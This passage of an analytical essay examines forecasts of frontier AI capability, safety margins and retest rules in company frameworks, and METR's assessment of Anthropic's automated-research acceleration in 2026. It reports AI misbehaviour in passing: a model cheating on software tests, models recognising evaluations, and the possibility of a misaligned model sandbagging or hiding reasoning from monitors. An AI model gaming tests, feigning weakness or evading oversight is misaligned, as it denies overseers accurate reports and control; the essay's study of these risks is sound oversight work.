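- The measured abilities fitted the trend in effective training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning traces were harder to monitor than METR would assume.
- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
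- OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.
- The assumptions behind the 20-hour bound were reasonable. OpenAI supported this with confidential information.

METR did not verify any of these statements, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the arrangement as robust oversight. The assurance about techniques matters most for the forecast date, because a much better internal tool would raise the starting level. The last assurance is harder to assess because outsiders can't see what OpenAI shared.

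The forecast also assumed that neither an exceptional algorithmic advance nor an unusually large increase in compute would break the trend. METR could not rule out either, and it had been making forward-looking projections for only about eight months. This assumption can matter more than the percentile. If there is a 10% chance of a break within six months, and any break would push capability past the bound, the chance of exceeding the bound is about 12%. The statistical error measured by the bootstrap accounts for only two of those percentage points. An assurance about OpenAI's compute plans for the next six months would have been very useful to the forecast.

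### Whether the bound held

Under METR's standard scoring, the published results for OpenAI's models stayed far below the bound. akimakimov records 6.6 hours for GPT-5.2 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. An AI-generated news report by Smith gives about 5.7 hours for GPT-5.4. The dates in the table come from METR's list of updates.

| Model | Result added | 50% horizon when added | Share of 13 h 25 min |
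|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (high) | 4 February 2026 | 6.6 hours | 49% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 February 2026 | 6.5 hours | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 10 April 2026 | 5.7 hours | 42% |

METR's March correction can only strengthen this result, since it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. But the margin is less certain than the point estimates suggest. *2026-02-05 Daily Ai News* (Dan, 2026) gives an interval of 3 hours 20 minutes to 17 hours 30 minutes for GPT-5.2, so its true horizon could have been above the projection, though still below 20 hours. According to Smith, GPT-5.4 reaches about 13 hours if cheating counts as success. METR has not published a horizon for GPT-5.5.

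A bound that should fail only one time in forty would probably have held even with a mediocre forecasting method, so the central trend is a more demanding test. METR added GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to its newer chart in February, with a horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes on the larger task suite. From there, a doubling time of 207 days gives a horizon of about 5.7 hours by GPT-5.4's release in March, and a doubling time of 131 days gives about 7 hours. GPT-5.4's measured horizon was close to the lower figure. Progress was uneven, since GPT-5.2 had already reached 6.6 hours in December and OpenAI's next two measured models did no better.

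The comparison with the bound is less exact because METR made the forecast on the original tasks but measured the later models on the larger suite. In METR's comparison of the two suites, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 11% on the larger suite, and the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose by 37% from 173 minutes. If the bound also rises by 37%, it becomes about 18 hours, which would put OpenAI's models even further below it than the table shows.

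The forecast also covered OpenAI's unreleased models, which nobody outside the company could measure in April. The best evidence about them came on 26 June, when METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Under METR's sixty-day allowance for internal models, OpenAI could have had a model as capable as Sol by 27 April, just before the forecast period ended. Sol's horizon is below the bound if its cheating runs count as failures, and far above it if they are excluded. The bound held for the released models with published results, but whether it held for OpenAI's internal models is unknown.

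Anthropic's models improved faster. The bound did not apply to them, because METR had fitted its growth rates to OpenAI's models, but they show the risk of treating the bound's April value of 13 hours 25 minutes as a limit for the whole industry. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had an original estimate of 14.5 hours, above that value, and a corrected estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes, just below it. Because the bound rises over time, Opus 4.6 may have exceeded the lower February value even after the correction. However, METR estimates that removing the noise in the human task times would reduce the model's figure to 7 hours 38 minutes.

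The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* puts Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That is above the original projection for April, but not necessarily above the adjusted projection of 18 hours. Even the larger suite can't show whether the model passed 20 hours.

An inability claim about one company's models can remain true after a competitor's model passes the capability level the claim depends on. For the two threats METR examined, it matters little to the public which company reaches that level first. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), METR announced that it would combine assessments of individual companies into public assessments of the whole industry, using extrapolation as one kind of evidence alongside tests, real-world effects and information from the companies.

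## Setting margins, retest dates and expiry conditions

A crossing date only helps if the developer acts on it in time. Because tests are months apart and safeguards take months to build, the developer needs a warning while the model is still well short of the capability threshold. The size of that margin depends on the doubling time.

### How large the margin has to be

Suppose a developer tests every T months and needs L months to build its safeguards. As with precursor abilities, the worst case is a model that passes the alarm level just after a test, so the safeguards are ready L + T months later. If ability doubles every D months, by then it has grown by a factor of

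2^((L + T)/D)

The alarm level has to be at least this factor below the threshold.

| Safeguards take | Tests come every | D = 7 months | D = 4 months | D = 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 9 months | 1 month | 2.7 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| 9 months | 6 months | 4.4 | 13 | 35 |

If the threshold were a time horizon of 20 hours, the alarms in the first row would have to go off at about 11, 7 and 5 hours. At the fastest pace in the last row, the alarm would have to go off at 34 minutes, which leading models passed long ago. A developer in that position can no longer set a margin and should already be building safeguards.

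More frequent testing shortens only T. If safeguards take nine months to build and capability doubles every four months, capability would still grow by a factor of 4.8 during that work, even with continuous testing. Frequent tests may also be less accurate. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a three-month schedule forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones and better methods, so the company moved to six months. With a four-month doubling time, capability grows by a factor of 1.7 in the extra three months. The longer interval is safer only if hurried evaluators would have underestimated the model by more than that factor.

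The lead time is uncertain too. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set itself a goal in February 2026 of developing an automated method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards). The method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such finds. The target date was 1 January 2027, more than ten months away, and Anthropic warned that progress on a research problem was hard to predict. It finished on 6 October, after seven and a half months. At a four-month doubling time, the planned lead time alone requires a factor of 6.0, and the actual one requires 3.7. A similar project could just as easily finish late, and this one was only part of a full set of safeguards.

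The formula also assumes the test result is correct. Barry found that the choice of tasks often changes a measured horizon by a factor of two, so a developer has to double the margin to allow for this.

### Which crossing date to plan for

A forecast gives a distribution of crossing dates, and the developer has to choose one date by which the safeguards should be ready. If they are ready too early, the developer pays for protection nobody needs yet, and some users find that the model refuses harmless requests. If they are ready too late, people can use a dangerous model without protection. Call the cost of each month too early C_early and the cost of each month too late C_late. The expected total is lowest at the date s for which

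P(crossing before s) = C_early / (C_early + C_late)

Moving the date s one day later saves a day of loss from being early if the crossing has not happened by then, and adds a day of loss from being late if it has. At the best date, the expected saving equals the expected added loss.

The table applies the rule to the earlier forecast for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a central estimate of 378 days from release and an error of about 211 days either way. It treats 20 hours as if it were the real threshold and assumes a normal distribution and nine months of work.

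| Cost of a late month | Percentile | Safeguards ready by | Work starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as an early month | 50th | Early December 2026 | Early March 2026 |
| 9 times an early month | 10th | Mid-July 2026 | Mid-October 2025 |
| 19 times an early month | 5th | Early June 2026 | Early September 2025 |

In the last two rows, work has to start before the model's release in November 2025. A developer that waited for the model's test results would have started too late, so it would have needed a forecast from earlier models.

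Nobody can measure the cost ratio precisely. C_late has to be an expected loss, the chance of a catastrophe in an unprotected month multiplied by the damage. But a ratio near one is hard to defend for harms on the scale that safety cases consider, and planning for the median date implies a ratio of one.

Using an early percentile also makes the developer more cautious when the forecast is poor. If the error were twice as large, the median would not change, but the 10th percentile would be four and a half months earlier.

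### Retest rules in company frameworks

Company rules base the timing of new tests on calendar time, effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or a judgement that a model has changed significantly. The table compares Anthropic's successive rules with older wording from two competitors. It takes the competitors' wording from quotations in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, a 2025 Machine Intelligence Research Institute critique by Collman, Rogero and Brewer.

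| Framework | When the developer tests or reports again | How it allows for future progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | At 4× effective compute or after three months | A 6× buffer |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | At 4× effective compute or after six months of post-training improvements | Informal estimates of the effect of further scaling and research |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses for some models | A section on future monitoring and safeguards |
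| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | At regular "early warning evaluations" | An alert threshold |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | At more than 2× effective compute or after a major algorithmic breakthrough | Restrictions on models it predicts will reach "critical" risk |

To compare compute with time, a forecaster needs a growth rate. A footnote in Anthropic's 2026 policy uses ninefold growth in effective compute per year as an example. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes 7.6 months, so the six-month limit comes first. At 81-fold growth a year, it would take only 3.8 months, and the compute trigger would come first. A compute trigger therefore leads to earlier retests when scaling speeds up. The fixed six-month limit ensures a retest even when improvements come from prompting, tools and fine-tuning, which may use little compute.

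At ninefold growth a year, a 6× buffer lasts almost ten months. Testing every three months leaves nearly seven months for safeguards, and testing every six months leaves less than four. Anthropic lengthened the testing interval and dropped the buffer in the same revision, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large the buffer should be. Instead, the company had to make an affirmative case that its models were far enough from the thresholds.

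The 2026 policy has no compute trigger. Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Without such a decision, the latest Risk Report may be seven months out of date just before the next one, partly because each report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication. At a four-month doubling time, ability grows by a factor of 3.4 in seven months.

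In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeats its commitment to write a full sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5. It made the commitment to avoid relying on difficult, subjective assessments of whether a model had reached the threshold for automated AI research. The company therefore does the extra work before it knows that the work is necessary.

Google DeepMind's alert threshold is the closest of these rules to the margin formula, but it leaves out the time needed to build safeguards. It looks ahead only to the next regular test, so it requires a factor of 2^(T/D). A model just under the alert threshold at one test could be at the critical level by the next, before the developer has started work on safeguards. Google DeepMind addresses this in its response plan, which "may involve" putting deployment or further development on hold. A firm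 commitment to stop could replace lead time, because a delayed model can't harm the public. Collman and colleagues object that "may" leaves the company free to continue.

Collman and colleagues criticised the 2023 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI replaced in April 2025, but their criticism applies to any compute trigger. They argue that nobody knows how often a developer has to test to catch every important change, and that a rule allowing a 1.5-fold scale-up without a test assumes that no dangerous ability will appear within that step. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also lists sudden change with scale among the limitations of its assessment of misalignment. A margin calculated from a doubling time does not protect against such a jump.

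### A forecast for regulators

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a crossing date. Developers can sign the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act, and signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the Code's criteria (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The Code's safety chapter calls for an estimate of when a developer will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution.

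A regulator could compare this estimate with the developer's own schedule, but only if it also knows how long the developer needs to prepare safeguards. Suppose a developer expects to reach the next tier in 12 months, tests every six months and needs nine months for safeguards. In the worst case, the wait for the next test and the safeguard work add up to 15 months, so the developer is already three months behind by its own figures. Regular estimates would also show whether a developer tends to expect the next tier later than it arrives.

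### Conditions instead of an expiry date

A safety case can also lapse when something specific changes, regardless of the date. Anthropic (2025) took this approach in a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged the risk very low but not negligible. Its argument relied partly on inability, because Opus 4 often failed at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes and could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them. The argument also relied on monitoring and on evidence about the model's goals.

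Anthropic listed 13 claims that the argument depends on and gave examples of what would put each one in doubt. Several of the examples limit how far a newer model may improve before the company has to investigate again:

- Developers fine-tune a model with at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as the previous covered model, or pretrain it in a way that brings gains worth a fivefold increase in compute.
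- A model's reasoning improves on that of Opus 4 by at least as much as frontier models improved in three months of early 2025.
- A new method lets a model fail less than half as often as Opus 4 on any of the sabotage tests.
- A model performs at least as well as Opus 4 but does far more of its reasoning outside text that humans can read.

Other conditions concern how people use the model. For example, the argument comes into question if fewer than 25 technical staff can see what the model does in a setting where sabotage is possible, or if no expert properly reviews a critical safety function that the model has taken over.

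The fivefold limit compares each model only with the one before it, so two fourfold steps would both pass despite producing a sixteenfold increase. The limit on reasoning closes much of this gap because it always compares the new model with Opus 4. It is also tighter. Three months of progress multiplies the time horizon by 1.7 if the horizon doubles every four months, whereas effective compute growing ninefold a year takes almost nine months to increase fivefold.

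Under these conditions, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 was still within the scope of the report but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were not. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both newer models were more likely to recognise that they were being tested. Anthropic had released both before it finalised the report in October 2025, so the report did not cover its newest models when it came out. A compute trigger or a capability forecast probably would not have excluded Haiku 4.5, because the main problem was how it behaved in tests.

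METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low for Opus 4 and other models within the scope. It also agreed that Opus 4.1 was within the scope, partly based on information Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic explained how it had estimated the increase in effective compute between models, but METR could not directly verify the figures. An outsider without access to this information can't tell whether a new model has passed the fivefold limit.

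METR's reviewers also thought that very expensive scaffolding, such as taking a vote over 1,000 attempts, might let Opus 4 do many hour-long software tasks reliably, though they did not think this would make it dangerous. They were more doubtful about Anthropic's claim that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since a misaligned model might do so to mislead researchers about the long-term trend while it waited for a better opportunity. Anthropic responds to the general worry about pretence by arguing that Opus 4 fits a gradual trend across many models, so a model would have had to go quickly from real unreliability to convincing pretence. This is a good argument in the case of Opus 4, but it becomes weaker as models get better at deception.

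METR asked Anthropic to make more predictions of model performance in advance, which would reveal surprises. These predictions would also help with the main disadvantage of expiry conditions, which is that the developer gets no notice before one fails and then needs a new argument at once. With a forecast, the developer can start preparing that argument months earlier. Conditions are better at catching changes that no trend predicts. According to METR (2026), Anthropic used both models and conditions again in February 2026, when its report on Opus 4.6 also considered "similar future models".

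### Margins without stated reasons

Collman and colleagues reviewed the frameworks of five companies and found no process for assigning probabilities to the risks. None of the companies says how often it expects a test to miss a dangerous ability, or how many false alarms it would accept to make misses rarer. OpenAI's 2023 framework let the company investigate and overrule an alarm but gave it no way to notice a miss.

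A stated miss rate would change the margin. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of missing a model that is past the alarm level. A margin that covers one test interval fails in 10% of the worst cases, while a margin that covers two fails in only 1% if misses are independent. With three-monthly tests, three months for safeguards and a four-month doubling time, covering the second interval raises the required factor from 2.8 to 4.8. But misses are unlikely to be independent, because evaluators who elicit a model's capabilities poorly once will probably do so again. Even the larger factor may therefore be too small.

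Collman and colleagues argue that even a rough guess at the chance of disaster helps, because a 20% chance calls for different decisions from a 0.2% chance. NASA often publishes both its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would halt. A reader can accept this argument without sharing their belief that frontier AI research will probably end in disaster.

Stelling and colleagues scored 12 company frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a defined risk tolerance, nobody can say whether an alarm at the 10th percentile is early enough. The scores measure companies' written commitments, not their practices, and predate Anthropic's 2026 policy.

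Developers have reasons for leaving the numbers out. Anthropic found that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too strict, and that prescribed methods became outdated as research advanced. It also argues that if one developer pauses alone, the least careful companies may set the pace of development. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be practical while the science is uncertain, although it prevents outsiders from judging a company's plans before the risks appear. A company that adopted every leading practice its peers use would still score only 39% on risk analysis, compared with 75% on governance. The researchers suggest that methods for analysing frontier risks may still be under development.

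Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself whether the argument is good. The policy requires outside review when a report covers models past the automated-research threshold and omits important information, or when the trust that helps oversee Anthropic asks for it. Anthropic's plans for better safeguards are also not binding. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic calls them "no hard commitments", although Anthropic says missing them would reflect poorly on it.

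Uncertainty about the right buffer is a reason to revise the number often, and perhaps to make it larger, but a company should still set one. The pilot report shows that Anthropic can set provisional limits, such as five times the compute or half the failure rate, and still leave room to investigate when a model passes one. The competition argument is stronger, because it concerns what a company should do after a model passes a limit, not where to set the limit. Anthropic's policy commits it to delay its most capable models mainly if it has a significant lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards, though it may also pause in other cases.

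In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Such a pause gives a developer more time to prepare for public misuse, but it protects less against harm from internal use.

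## When the trend changes: Anthropic's claims about automated research in 2026

A forecast with a constant doubling time assumes that developers will keep improving their models at the same rate. That rate can change if developers find a new way to train models or train one with far more compute than the trend implies, or if AI systems speed up the research that produces the next models.

A new training method may speed up progress only for a while, as *METR Time Horizons* predicts for reinforcement learning. An unusually large training run lifts one model above the trend line without making the line steeper. Help from AI could keep raising the pace of progress, because each better model speeds up work on its successor.

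The table shows how each change affects a forecast. The threshold is six doublings away, and ability has so far doubled every six months.

| What happens | Wait until the crossing |
|---|---|
| The old pace continues | 36 months |
| One large training run adds two doublings at once | 24 months |
| The pace doubles for a year, then returns to normal | 24 months |
| The pace doubles and stays there | 18 months |
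| The pace doubles, then keeps rising so that it doubles again every year | 12 months |

In the first few months after the pace doubles, the scores look much the same whether the faster pace ends after a year, holds steady or keeps rising. A forecaster may need more than a year of data to tell these cases apart.

### How long a change stays hidden

Suppose ability has doubled every six months and now begins to double every three. A new score arrives every two months, and each score is typically off by half a doubling. To see the change, an analyst fits a line to the new scores and compares its slope with the old one. The standard error of the new slope is

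σ / (Δ × √(n(n² − 1)/12))

where σ is the noise in each score, Δ is the time between scores and n is the number of scores. The slope has risen from 1/6 to 1/3 of a doubling per month, a difference of 1/6. With four scores, that difference is only 1.5 standard errors. With five scores, spread over eight months, it is 2.1, which just passes the usual test of two standard errors.

After eight months, the analyst would have a little more than a half chance of detecting the change through the noise. After ten months, the chance is nearly 80%. The next table gives the number of scores needed to detect other changes of pace. The last column shows how far ability will have risen above the old forecast by then.

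| New pace | Scores needed | Months | Ability compared with the old forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old | 11 | 20 | 2.0 times |
| 1.5 times | 8 | 14 | 2.2 times |
| 2 times | 5 | 8 | 2.5 times |
| 3 times | 4 | 6 | 4.0 times |

A sharper acceleration can be detected sooner, but it makes the forecast more wrong until then. These waits are also underestimates, because the analyst in the example knows the old slope exactly and when the change began. Someone who picks the date of the break after looking at the scores will sometimes mistake noise for a break.

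### A threshold for the pace of progress

Most capability thresholds concern what a model can do. Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns how fast its models improve, so the company can know that it has passed the threshold only by detecting a trend break. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in Anthropic's policy of July 2026. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was writing for herself. By her account, a model reaches the threshold when two conditions hold:

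1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to go twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly the result of AI automating research, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

Anthropic plans to have certain safeguards ready by then. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, they include monitoring everything in its own AI development and making its models harder to steal. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) If the company waits for a doubled pace to show clearly in its scores, the safeguards will be about eight months late in the example above. The words "or expects" in the first condition allow it to act earlier, on a forecast.

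According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic wrote in an amended filing for its share offering that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might not recognise a future one in time.

### From February to September

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

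The reviewers' most important objection for forecasting was that the argument addressed only full automation and left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially well before it could do the research alone. METR asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would change earlier. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied heavily on material the public couldn't see, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

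METR still agreed that the risk was very low. By May, it had its own test results for Opus 4.6, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. This was reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but most of it became available only after the release, which is too late for a developer that needs a conclusion on release day.

Meanwhile, researchers disagreed about how much AI was already helping. In April, the safety research organisation Redwood Research questioned a fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic had reported for Claude Mythos. Its post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes this to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to have no AI if its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely.

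A May survey by METR (2026) shows how much such figures depend on the question asked. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but put the increase in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times. In July, Kwa (2026) tried to use code output instead of self-reports. Anthropic's contributors had merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, assuming each line was as good and as concise as before. Colleagues at METR disagreed with him, and AI may well write longer code for the same job.

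Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the report's main claim about pace was that AI made the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says the rating for automated research stayed at "low", although METR says Anthropic had argued for "very low" in February. The company was less sure of the rating than before because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Such tests can no longer show a margin, so the argument has to rest on measurements of pace.

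The same report disclosed an unreleased system called Model 2, which SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) describes as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The report covered events only up to 15 July, as Zvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*, so its information was already a month old.

In September, Anthropic published the kind of measure METR had asked for, one that could change before benchmark scores do. Its R&D Automation Index sorts research work into six levels, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. No measured area had reached AL5.

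Two data points are too few for a forecast, but an S-curve through 1% in February and 26% in August would reach 50% in October 2026 and 90% in early 2027. Zvi quotes an extrapolation of Anthropic's data by the writer Benjamin Todd, who expects Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027 and perhaps come close to full automation by the end of that year. The index measures who does the work, so a company could hand over a quarter of its tasks to AI without improving its models any faster.

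Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up were rising too. Zvi reports estimates of at least 1.5 in the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. Cotra quotes Anthropic as writing, in the filing for its share offering at the start of November, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### METR's eleven weeks of access

On 5 November, METR published two documents about Anthropic. One assessed how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The other reviewed the section on automated research in the August Risk Report.

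For the assessment, METR staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. Zvi quotes METR's list of what they could use, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, spending on AI agents, counts of merged code, staff surveys and about 15 interviews. METR staff also met frequently with two of the Anthropic researchers who knew most about measuring the acceleration. Anthropic refused a few requests for data it considered too sensitive.

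METR's main measurement used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised its staff.

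According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its estimate is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku card because it includes models Anthropic had not yet released. The estimate was lower without the newest of these. The Indian Express reports that training finished in July for Model 2, in August or September for Model 3, and in September or October for Model 4.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI. It called this number very uncertain, however, and thought other causes had mattered a lot in late 2025. Rodriguez explains that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not easily explain why it lasted a year.

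Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because staff answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

The public can't check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from a report of about 100 pages. METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but it kept the right to disclose that it had accepted redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the missing parts, which they did. METR also warned that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret the evidence.

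Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that an exact account of the speed-up was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster too. He added that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although it was hard to say exactly how much AI was contributing. His argument about other developers has some force, since explaining how to speed up research would add to the risk METR was describing. But it applies less obviously to disclosing the size of the speed-up than to disclosing its causes.

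METR's review of the August report bears on how far outsiders can rely on such statements. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes the review's finding that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". The reviewers had compared the public version with a private one and other internal data. Anthropic had written that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. The published statement was accurate, but readers could not tell from it that the actual figure was only 1.5% below two.

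A separate arrangement may make outsiders less dependent on Anthropic's wording. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October that six METR employees had received access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. The METR employees can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited categories, such as customer data and certain details of model architecture.

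### What public models would have shown

Most of the evidence for a lasting change in slope comes from unreleased models. Zvi thinks these models rule out the possibility that ability jumped with Mythos and otherwise grew at the old rate. He says someone who looked only at public models could still argue for it.

In the earlier example, with a score every two months for a year, a doubled pace differs from the old one by 3.5 standard errors. Without the last three scores, the difference is only 1.5 standard errors. An outsider who has to wait for releases doesn't have those last scores, and so has more trouble telling a new slope from noise.

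A one-off jump can also look like a faster pace. Suppose that, in the example with seven scores, ability grows at the old rate throughout, apart from a one-off gain of one doubling in the middle of the year. A straight line fitted to these scores is 1.64 times as steep as the old one. Rodriguez reports that the philosopher Toby Ord objects to METR's result on these grounds. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Allowing for that gain, Ord estimates that progress was about 1.4 times as fast as before.

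METR ruled out faster growth in training compute over the period, but that doesn't rule out Ord's reading, because a single large run could lift the scores even if compute grew at its usual average rate. More scores from models after Mythos would help to decide between the two readings. They should run parallel to the old trend line but above it if Ord is right, and keep pulling away from it if METR is right. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher quoted by Rodriguez, replies that METR did not rely mainly on the test scores, which were just the part of the evidence that Anthropic left unredacted. METR did find that the redacted evidence strengthened its belief in a twofold speed-up, so Ord can't examine the strongest evidence against his reading.

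The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced by what he found. METR repeated its analysis with different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and almost every version gave a speed-up of about a factor of two. But the acceleration looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with competitors' models instead of with earlier Anthropic models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests than its rivals had.

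In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that the speed-up might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Infobae adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. METR also thought its figure could be too low, for example because automating more of the research might speed up progress further.

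Industry-wide data can show an acceleration when no company has accelerated. In the spring, Todd reported in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total grows faster, even if both companies keep growing at their old rates. A trend line through the best models of all companies can bend for the same reason when a faster-improving company takes the lead.

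### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

Cotra concludes from the METR report and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, though she had not seen the unredacted report. According to UA.News, Anthropic said in its amended filing that it had not identified any current model as past the threshold and was still evaluating the data. McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood.

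Much of the disagreement depends on what "twice as fast" is compared with. Progress was 1.9 times as fast as in the past, and METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. AI therefore supplied about 0.72 of the extra 0.9. Without it, progress would have been about 1.18 times as fast as in the past, so AI made progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Anthropic used this kind of comparison in the August report when it denied that AI had made its research twice as fast. Cotra reads the policy as comparing the current pace with the past and requiring only that AI be a plausible cause. On that reading, Anthropic was at or just short of the threshold in October, though it was still some way off when compared with progress without AI.

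The measurement is too imprecise to settle such a close case. If we treat METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 as a rough probability distribution, the benchmark scores alone imply about a 40% chance that the true ratio was at least two. METR's baseline may also differ from the policy's, which is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic had once sustained a faster rate than its average for March 2024 to October 2025, the ratio would be lower.

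Still, the condition includes progress that Anthropic expects, which favours Cotra's view. A company that measures 1.9, sees no major obstacle ahead and has more capable models in training would need a specific reason to expect less than two. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic settled the matter in a later filing, which stated that it had crossed its own threshold, based on the models it expected next and the current pace, and that it was evaluating the implications.

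If Anthropic had set 1.5 as the limit for starting preparations, the September estimate for Opus 5.5 would already have reached it. When a quantity takes most of a year to measure, an early limit like this serves the same purpose as the margin below an ordinary capability threshold.

### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Cotra's larger worry is that the speed-up will compound. She first estimates how much faster researchers must be working if overall progress is twice as fast. If training compute keeps growing at the same rate, and it and better algorithms each supplied half of the earlier growth in effective compute, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

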